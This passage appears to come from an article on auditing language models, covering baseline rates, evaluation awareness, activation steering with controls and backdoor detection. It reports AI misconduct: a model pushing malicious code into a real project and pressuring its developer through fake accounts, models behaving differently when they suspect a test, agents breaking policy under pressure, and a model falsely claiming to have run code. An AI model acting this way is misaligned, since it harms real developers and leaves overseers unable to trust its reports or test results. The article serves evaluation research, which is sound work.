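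After finding a pattern, the researchers sampled many more responses to estimate its rate. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses to the prompt and others in nearly all of them. These rates are high because the search selected prompts that elicit the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in half of the responses to a certain kind of prompt, but only one conversation in 100,000 contains such a prompt, these prompts account for about five occurrences in a million conversations, which could still be too many if the harm is severe.

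Search can also miss behaviours. *WeirdChat* covers only those that a single user message can bring out. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar (2026) describes how existing evolutionary search methods often converge on a small family of successful prompts and miss other ways a model fails. Shelar instead evolves several groups of prompts in parallel and keeps a reserve from which new groups can form.

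A search may also find strings that no real user would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of user request that lead a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. A category has to be broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to trigger the violation reliably. Such categories seem more useful to an auditor than single prompts, because it is easier to estimate how many users will make a certain kind of request than how many will send one exact message.

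### Models that recognise the test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves in the test as it would with a real user. The main threat to that assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Models had some of this ability by 2025. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

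Recent models also often consider that they might be in a test. Mythos Preview privately did so in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in the tests most relevant to loss of control, such as those on resisting shutdown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference doesn't measure how fast awareness is growing. But in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models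 easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Reading a model's reasoning can miss part of this awareness. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 doesn't always put it into words.

Auditors need to know whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. In a more direct test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more frequent. This suggests that awareness had been improving the model's behaviour in those tests, although suppressing activations can also have side effects unrelated to awareness.

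For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge examine readouts of the model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't correct the test results without knowing the direction of the effect.

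Suppose, as the worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of cases. Then only eight of 200 clean responses are informative about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on the rate of the behaviour in those cases rises from 1.5% to 31%. If the model sometimes suspects a test without writing it down, fewer than eight are informative. Real models are probably not this extreme, but the auditor usually can't tell how close a model is to the worst case. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

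A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the evidence less when the model behaves badly. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and the original incident supports this advice because the developer was real.

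Good behaviour in a baseline test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and a baseline test alone can't distinguish the two. More realistic scenarios and comparisons with records of real use reduce the problem, though usually only the developer has those records.

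### What an audit report can say

If the behaviour appears at baseline, and a person has confirmed that the judge was right, the report can state that the model shows it without steering or further training. It can also give a rate for the tested prompts. For example, ten occurrences in 200 independent responses give a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The report should describe where the prompts came from, because a rate on ordinary user requests means something very different from a rate on prompts that a search selected. A few occurrences aren't enough to call the behaviour "natural", since that class requires a high average score.

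If the behaviour doesn't appear, the report can give an upper bound on its rate for the prompts, settings and judge used. For example, it could state that the judge found no cases in 200 independent responses to customer-service questions in English, so the rate on such questions is probably below 1.5%. The report should also state how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and treat the bound as unreliable if this happened often. A baseline test doesn't include attempts to elicit the behaviour, so it can't establish that the model lacks the behaviour, or that the behaviour is steerable or intractable.

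## Testing whether steering amplifies a behaviour

If a behaviour is weak or absent at baseline, an auditor with access to the model's internals can test whether steering makes it stronger. The usual procedure comes from two papers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2024) describes steering with differences in activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) extends this to character traits, starting from a description of each trait in ordinary language. Zeng et al. combine the two methods.

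### From instructions to a steering vector

The auditor first turns the descriptions of the trait's high and low ends into two opposed instructions. The model then answers the same questions under both instructions, because if the questions differed, the vector would partly reflect their topics. Bas and Novak used five instructions of each kind with 20 questions, for a total of 200 examples per behaviour.

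Models don't always follow such instructions, so a judge should score the responses, and the auditor should keep only those that match their instruction. When Zeng and colleagues told the less scrupulous version of gpt-oss-20b to be evil, its responses had a mean evil score of 55.59 and a standard deviation of 41.02, so many of them must have scored low. Including those low-scoring responses as examples of evil would bring the two averages closer together and weaken the vector.

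Next, the auditor runs the remaining responses through the model and records the activations at one layer. Zeng and colleagues average these over all the words of a response, so that each response counts once, whatever its length. If h(x) is this average for response x, the steering vector is

v = (mean of h(x) over responses with the trait) − (mean of h(x) over responses without it)

To steer the model, the auditor replaces each activation h at that layer with

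h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. The auditor does this for every word that the model processes.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three responses with the trait have activations (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), and three without it have (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). If the model's activation is (1, 2) without steering, it changes as follows:

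| Strength | Calculation | Steered activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 0.5 | (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 1 | (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| 2.5 | (1, 2) + 2.5 × (3, 1) | (8.5, 4.5) |

At a strength of 1, the activation equals that of one of the responses with the trait. At 2.5, its first coordinate is 8.5, although none of the six responses had a first coordinate above 5. The effect is similar with real vectors, because adding v once to the average activation without the trait always gives the average activation with it. Zeng and colleagues' maximum strength of 2.5 therefore moves the activations 2.5 times the distance between the two averages.

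The auditor raises the steering strength in steps and scores the responses for the trait at each step. A judge should also score the responses for coherence and relevance to the question, because a trait score means little if the model has stopped answering the question. Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Steered responses averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. Weaker steering would probably have lowered these scores less. The auditor should set minimum scores for coherence and relevance before the test and ignore any strength at which the responses fall below either minimum.

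The number of examples used to make a vector also affects the curve. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. If a curve peaks early, the auditor can collect more examples before concluding that the trait barely responds to steering.

### What a rising curve can mean

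Suppose steering raises a model's sycophancy score from 10 to 50 and the responses stay coherent. Training may have suppressed the model's tendency to flatter users, and steering may have revealed it. But the model may only represent the concept of flattery, as any model trained on enough novels would, and steering that concept may make it produce flattery. Or the steering may be strong enough to create the behaviour by forcing the activations into a state they would never reach in normal use.

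The auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the curve alone. The curve also adds little evidence that the model can flatter, because the auditor could make the vector only after the model had written flattering responses on instruction. Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours included talking like a pirate, and steering a model to talk like a pirate wouldn't show that it had been suppressing that behaviour.

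An auditor who suspects a suppressed tendency expects the behaviour to appear more readily than in comparable models, either in some ordinary situations or after a little further training. Steering could be evidence for this only if models with the tendency respond to it differently from models without it.

Bas and Novak's comparison with prompting shows which kinds of behaviour respond well. They compared the average trait scores from steering with those from telling the same model to adopt the behaviour:

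| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering works well for a model's internal dispositions and badly for behaviours that require specific knowledge. The claim about knowledge is plausible, because one direction can hardly contain the details of Marie Curie's life. The claim about dispositions is less certain, because prompting produced nearly the same scores for personality and misaligned behaviours. These results could come from a model that is good at acting out familiar concepts as easily as from one with dispositions of its own. The high score for personality traits is also hard to reconcile with Bas and Novak's dose-response curves, in which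 personas peaked higher than personality traits.

One of their largest gains over prompting was on hallucination, where steering scored more than 60 points higher. For this trait, damage to the model can look like successful steering, because a model that loses track of the question will probably also make things up.

For now, an auditor has to test how well steering works rather than predict it from the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours between how much the positive and negative examples differed and how well the behaviour responded to steering. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun's finding that well-separated examples made steering more reliable, because Braun also considered how consistently the examples differed.

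### Controls

The simplest control for whether a gain depends on the particular vector is to steer with random vectors of the same length. If these raise the score as much as the trait vector does, any disturbance of that size would have produced the gain. The auditor should use several random vectors, because their effects vary. With 20 of them, a trait vector that is no better than they are has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of producing the largest gain.

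Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about one degree of a right angle to any given direction. Real activations also seem to vary mainly along a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they varied noticeably along only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions, according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. That measurement used 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 200 such directions, so the true number may be higher, but most of a random vector probably still points in directions that the model hardly uses.

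Shuffling the labels provides a stricter control. The auditor splits the same responses into two sets at random and subtracts one set's average from the other's. The resulting vector reflects real differences between the model's responses, such as their length and topic, but has no systematic connection with the trait. The two averages will be close together, so the vector will be short and the auditor has to scale it up to the length of the trait vector.

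The auditor can also steer with a negative strength, which subtracts the vector and should weaken the trait. If adding and subtracting the vector both raise the score, the cause is probably a general disturbance. However, a trait with a baseline score of 2 has almost no room to fall, so this check is least informative for the best-hidden behaviours. In that case, the auditor can instruct the model to show the trait and then test whether subtracting the vector weakens it.

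A model that only knows what flattery is could pass all of these tests. To look for a suppressed tendency, the auditor needs to compare the model with one believed to lack the behaviour, such as the version from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning. If the two respond equally to steering, the test gives no evidence that the suspect model has a suppressed tendency. If the suspect model responds much more strongly, it may have a tendency that the other lacks, or it may be easier to steer in general. The auditor should therefore also compare the two models on unrelated traits.

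With invented numbers, the results for flattery might look like this:

| Test | Change in flattery score |
|---|---|
| Flattery vector added | +40 |
| 20 random vectors of the same length | −3 to +6 |
| 20 vectors from shuffled labels | −4 to +9 |
| Flattery vector subtracted, with the model instructed to flatter | −35 |
| Flattery vector added in the comparison model | +38 |

The flattery vector clearly does more than disturb the model. But the comparison model responds almost as strongly, so the results provide no evidence that the suspect model has a suppressed tendency to flatter. If the comparison model had gained only 5 points, the auditor would have good reason to look for ordinary prompts that lead the suspect model to flatter users.

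Zeng and colleagues ran no controls with random vectors or shuffled labels, and they did not systematically test negative steering strengths. They acknowledge that these tests are needed to separate the effect of a trait's vector from the effects of disturbing the activations in general, and they limit their claims to how the outputs respond. They still call steerable traits "latent", but without the controls this is only one possible interpretation of the gains.

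### Why the vector is not unique

Even if a vector passes these tests, geometrically different vectors may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this for small changes to the activations, where the change in the model's output is approximately

αJv

Here J is a matrix that gives the effect of each activation on each output. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then adding w to the steering vector v does not change the output, because J(v + w) = Jv. If the output in the two-dimensional example above depended only on the first coordinate, the vectors (3, 1), (3, 8) and (3, −20) would all steer the model in the same way, as would any other vector with first coordinate 3.

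The proof relies on an approximation that gets worse as steering gets stronger. It also assumes that the directions with no effect are always the same, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and compared the responses to 100 new prompts. On average, the trait scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. In another experiment, they made a second vector for each trait from the direction along which the activations varied most. It often pointed in a very different direction from the first, but the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

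These results are weaker than they look. The random vectors had a length of 1, so adding them barely changed the steering vectors if those were much longer. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on the trait.

A further test used random vectors as long as the steering vectors and measured changes in the scores the model gives each possible next word. Adding a random vector to the steering vector changed these scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, so steering with and without the random vector was far from equivalent. Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath point out. Some difference is expected, because replacing a vector with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the activations about 1.41 times as far as adding the second vector to the first. From this alone,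 adding should have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. In Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73, as expected. In Llama it was 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that the added vectors had less effect than distance alone would predict.

The experiments show that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that the vectors' other effects are the same. The similar scores are enough to show that an auditor can't conclude that two models represent a trait differently just because their vectors differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the problem concerns what a vector reveals about the model, not whether steering works.

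### Steering beyond natural values

A vector can also change a behaviour in a way that has little to do with how the model normally produces it. Che and Li (2026, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*) tested this on a published feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The feature tends to be more active when the model doesn't recognise the film, place or person in a question. Other researchers had found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features.

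On 400 questions about unfamiliar names, steering with this feature raised the share that the model declined to answer, for example by saying it didn't know, from 33% to 79%. This suggests the model uses the feature to decide whether to answer. To check, Che and Li set the feature, at the last word of the name, to a high value that it sometimes takes naturally. The share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

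Part of the difference between 46 points and 1.5 arises because the original steering also affected the rest of the prompt. Changing the feature only at the last word of the name, but to the extreme value that steering had reached, raised the share by 12 points. The fair comparison is therefore between 12 points and 1.5, which still suggests that most of the effect came from pushing the feature beyond its natural range.

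The test can detect effects at natural values. Che and Li ran the same test with a direction for refusal, setting it to the average value it takes on prompts the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 other prompts.

Persona vectors are differences between averages, so Che and Li's tests of directions computed the same way are more relevant to them. In Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li computed a direction separating familiar from unfamiliar names. They then measured the value along this direction for a question about an unfamiliar name and inserted it when the model processed a similar question about a familiar one. In Llama, this reproduced 89% of the natural difference between the two kinds of question in how often the model declined to answer, compared with 27% in Gemma. Inserting the familiar value into questions about unfamiliar names removed only 7% of the difference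 in Llama but 61% in Gemma.

In Llama, a natural value of the direction was almost enough to produce the behaviour, although the model hardly depended on the direction at that point. Che and Li acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated when they removed it. Results for names may not carry over to character traits, but these results are mixed enough that an auditor shouldn't assume that a persona vector does or doesn't play a natural role in the model.

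An auditor can at least check whether steering stays within the natural range. The position of an activation h along the vector v is

(h · v) / (v · v)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Adding αv raises this position by exactly α. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (1, 2) has a position of (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.5, and the highest position among the six responses is 1.6. A strength of up to 1.1 therefore stays within the range, while 2.5 goes far beyond it. A gain at the lower strengths is better evidence about the model's normal behaviour, although an activation can have a natural position along the vector and still be unusual in other directions.

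Steering more strongly may change the effect instead of amplifying it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength used. Because the vector was trained to do this, the result doesn't show that vectors made from averages often behave this way, only that they could. A judge that scores only one trait might miss the change, so the auditor should read some responses at each strength.

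### Using steering to find leads

Random vectors were decisive in a recent attempt to disarm backdoors, which are hidden harmful behaviours activated by a trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk from open-weight models that other people have modified. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the direction associated with refusal. The same person could also have added a backdoor.

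Harabor and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One steering direction came from six questions that Anthropic had published for building probes, simple classifiers that detect such backdoors from a model's activations. This direction worked no better than random ones. No single intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

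The experiment tested suppressing a behaviour, so it doesn't show that steering is bad at bringing one out. It does suggest that a direction that helps detect a behaviour may be of little use for controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss steering's damage to a model's written answers, which is a good reason to score coherence on full responses.

Steering can still be useful to an auditor, who doesn't always need to know why a method works. If steering suggests that a model may behave badly in a certain situation, the auditor can set up that situation with ordinary prompts and repeat the baseline test. If the behaviour appears, this unsteered result is evidence of it even if the vector had nothing to do with how the model normally produces it.

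There is good evidence that steering can show an auditor what to look for, at least in fine-tuned models, whose activations often differ from the original model's in ways that reveal the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured this difference on the first few words of random text. When the fine-tuned model was steered with it, the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data. An auditor could use this method without naming a trait in advance, but would need access to the model from before fine-tuning.

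Steering doesn't always require contrasting examples. Each neuron in certain layers of a model adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with these vectors and found that they worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

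Steering has been less successful at finding triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what a backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out when. They trained steering vectors to produce the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for known features that resembled those vectors. This identified the triggers of simple backdoors, but failed in more realistic cases. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark on which some other methods detected tampering, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An auditor shouldn't take a lack of leads from steering as evidence that the model has no trigger.

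### What "steerable" means in an audit report

An auditor who has run no controls can report only that the trait score rose when they added a particular vector. They should also report the layer, the steering strengths and how coherent the responses were, because readers can't interpret the increase without this information.

With controls, auditors can make a stronger claim. Using the invented results above, they could report that the flattery vector raised the score by 40 points, while none of the 20 random vectors raised it by more than 6 and none of the shuffled ones by more than 9. This shows that the model's output responds to that vector in particular. It doesn't show that the model has a hidden tendency to flatter, or how often users will encounter flattery. If the model responds much more strongly than a comparison model, auditors can give this as a reason for further testing, but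 they should not call the behaviour "suppressed" until it has appeared without steering.

How much a steerable trait matters also depends on who can steer the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add a vector to its activations, so a user could produce the trait whether or not the model already tends towards it. The auditor should also check whether an ordinary prompt has the same effect, as it nearly did for the misaligned behaviours in Bas and Novak's study. If it does, steering adds little to what a malicious user could already do. When a company offers a model only through its own service, users normally can't access the activations, so the steering result is mainly useful as a lead for the auditor to investigate.

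## What the 53-trait study found in two models

Zeng and colleagues applied their rule to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits come from four domains: how a clinician talks to patients, general style and personality (called "generic"), teaching young children, and working as an agent. The generic traits include the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that personality psychologists use most. They tested each trait at five layers and six strengths, which produced about 6,000 responses per trait. gpt-oss-20b judged all the responses, including its own.

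| Domain | Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 6 | 1 | 18.39 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 6 | 1 | 11.56 |
| Generic (19 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3 | 0 | 21.36 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11.30 |
| Teaching (8 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8.09 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3.66 |
| Agentic (9 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.78 |
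| | gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2.42 |
| All (53 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 | |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 | |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil", because the model refused to write examples of it.

The two models gave similar results in three of the four domains. All nine agentic traits were natural in both, as were all the teaching traits except "creative/playful", which was steerable in both, and "passionate", which was steerable in Qwen3-8B. The models differed mainly on generic traits, of which 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and seven in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training instilled some dispositions and suppressed others more firmly in gpt-oss-20b. They treat this as exploratory, since the models also differ in size and come from different developers.

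### Traits far from the default assistant

The five traits with the largest average gains in each model were:

| Qwen3-8B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 42.28 | Hyperbolic | 45.50 |
| Impolite | 40.78 | Creative/playful | 39.76 |
| Protocol-rigid (sticks to a checklist) | 39.32 | Excessive validation | 34.95 |
| Hallucinating | 38.57 | Sycophantic | 32.74 |
| Enmeshment (adopts the patient's view as its own) | 36.55 | Interpretive (infers too much from little) | 29.73 |

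Developers try to train most of these traits out of assistants. Playfulness is an exception, since few people would object to a playful teacher. All of the traits are unlike the default assistant's measured, businesslike style.

A study of three larger models supports this. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 240 traits and found that they varied mainly along one direction, with traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The study also computed a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. "Dramatic", which is similar in meaning to "hyperbolic", was one of the traits that pointed away from the assistant.

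The same study suggests another explanation for the large gains in hyperbole. When Lu and colleagues steered models strongly away from the default assistant, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style. A vector might therefore raise the hyperbole score just by pushing the model out of its usual character. Zeng and colleagues could test this by scoring hyperbole in the responses they had steered towards impoliteness or other traits. If it rose nearly as much there, the gain would not be specific to the hyperbole vector. They ran none of the usual steering controls, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

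The finding that steering barely moves the defaults is partly true by definition, because a trait counts as natural only if its gain is at most 10. The ceiling on scores also limits the gain, so in Qwen3-8B, no trait with a baseline above 58 could have gained as much as "hyperbolic" did.

A ceiling effect can't explain why steering towards some default traits lowered their scores. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards emotional containment (staying calm and steady when a patient is distressed) lowered the score for that trait by 15.44 points, and steering towards empathy lowered the empathy score by 8.37. As with the fall in humour, the vectors or the strong steering may have caused these drops, so the results don't show that such defaults are stable.

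### One psychologist's judgements

A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were, so Zeng and colleagues count 16 matches out of 17. The exception was an exploratory stance (asking open questions and tolerating uncertainty), which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation and neither model showed strongly by default.

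This is very unlikely to be chance. If the six natural traits had been picked at random from the 17, all six would be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 times.

However, the psychologist's judgements add little, because the researchers had already listed the same six traits as desirable norms when choosing which traits to study. Most clinicians would probably have sorted the list in nearly the same way, since the names and descriptions make most of the judgements easy. "Premature reassurance", for example, is a mistake by definition. The more substantial finding is that both models scored at least 70 on the six good traits and below 70 on the rest when answering single questions from hypothetical patients.

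That finding depends on the scores, and it is much harder to judge whether a particular response is empathetic than whether empathy is desirable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 responses from language models to mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists' agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained their ratings with different but coherent clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged.

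If trained psychiatrists disagree this much, a single judge model's scores for clinical traits are uncertain too. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge with another model only on "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic", none of which is a clinician trait.

### Agentic traits and ordinary helpfulness

Zeng and colleagues conclude from the nine natural agentic traits that agentic behaviour is part of how the models work by default. The result may instead reflect which traits they chose and how they tested them.

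The researchers intended each domain to mix desirable and undesirable behaviours, but the agentic list consists mostly of virtues, such as "resourceful", "collaborative" and "ethical". They expected models to show these traits by default, because developers train for them. The list does not include falsely claiming to have run code, which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model from the same developer, sometimes does.

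The trait closest to being undesirable is "opportunistic", whose description includes a warning about cutting corners. In one question for this trait, an agent's work has stalled when the user uploads slides that answer many of the open questions. The model has to say how it would change course. Any sensible answer would use the slides, which fits the description's "takes advantage of useful openings" without cutting any corners. A high score on such questions may mean only that the model gives helpful answers.

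Judges can also let a good overall impression raise the score on a specific trait, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* found halo effects of widely varying strength in language models that graded essays. In a comparison on the same traits, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of two trained human raters, so replacing the judge with a person might not solve the problem.

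A better check is to edit the response and see whether the score changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge's verdict must change after a small edit that alters the measured quality and stay the same after an edit that doesn't. For "resourceful", an auditor could rewrite a good response so that the agent gives up at the first obstacle but remains polite and well organised. If the score hardly falls, the judge is measuring general helpfulness.

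Agreement between two judges can't replace this check, since both may respond to the same superficial features. Chen and colleagues found that simple models given only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

Even with a valid judge, the study would measure only what the model says it would do. The agentic questions describe a situation and ask how the model would proceed, but the model has no tools and performs no task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of how an agent acts, and notes that people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas often don't predict their real decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models can predict an opponent's next move in a game and still fail to adapt to it.

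*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured this gap for agents that had to follow a policy. All three models expressed strong commitment to complying before each test, then broke the policy under pressure in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Their statements were accurate for most runs but gave no warning of the violations. An auditor could reasonably report that a model describes ethical conduct when asked, but would need tests with real tools and conflicting goals to report that it acts ethically.

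### The judge's own responses

gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses as well as those of Qwen3-8B, so any tendency to favour itself would distort the comparison between them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges for this tendency, including gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

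For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio depended heavily on the task. The model was about six times as likely to pass its own failures in programming, but showed no self-preference in medical conversations, the task most similar to the clinician traits. The medical result may understate the bias, because a panel of models that included gpt-oss-120b decided the correct verdicts.

Some apparent self-preference may also have a less worrying cause. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. They measured how often judges preferred equally wrong answers from other models. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. Judges in those experiments chose between two responses,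 so the figure may not apply when judges score single responses.

If gpt-oss-20b does favour itself, it would probably overrate its own desirable traits. This could help explain why it has seven natural generic traits and Qwen3-8B only three. Having an independent judge score the existing responses from both models would show how much of the difference remains.

Readers also can't check how much the responses to most traits varied. Zeng and colleagues began keeping individual scores partway through the study, so these are available for only 22 of the 53 traits. For those 22, the average standard deviation rose from 12.2 points without steering to 16.9 at the highest strength. The largest was 44.2, near the maximum of 50 that would occur if half the responses scored 0 and half scored 100. For the other 31 traits, a moderate average gain could come from a slight change in every response or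 from a few extreme ones.

### Steering two traits at once

The 19 generic traits form 171 pairs. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards both traits of each pair, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5. They then compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone:

- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points.
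- It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 and the other falls by more than 20 points.
- It is destructive if both fall by more than 20 points.

These definitions overlap. If two traits score 90 alone, and 60 and 30 together, the pair meets the definitions of both dominant and destructive.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average combined score (out of 200) |
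|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.53 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.93 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.02 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

All 40 destructive pairs combine two steerable traits, such as "angry" with "evil" or "evil" with "sarcastic". Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor, meaning that it may suppress the steerable trait it is paired with, but the two never collapse together.

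The 51 pairs without a collapse are weaker evidence for this than the number might suggest. Only three generic traits are natural in Qwen3-8B, so every pair includes at least one of these three. They seem to be agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquacity, and a long, diligent answer can be written in almost any tone. Natural traits also score at least 70 without steering, so two of them would have a combined score of at least 140 with no vectors. A constructive result for such a pair therefore doesn't show that the vectors worked together.

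Some destructive pairs may have collapsed because the combined steering was too strong. The vectors in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, so the sum of two equally long vectors would be √(2 + 2 × 0.24) ≈ 1.57 times as long as either. Steering with both at a strength of 2.5 is then like steering with a single vector of the same length at a strength of about 3.9. But the factor for constructive pairs is about 1.50, so the length of the sum alone can't explain which pairs collapsed.

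Real vectors also differ in length. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the longest trait vector changed from layer to layer, and that a longer vector can dominate the sum. The difference in length could account for some of the 67 dominant pairs.

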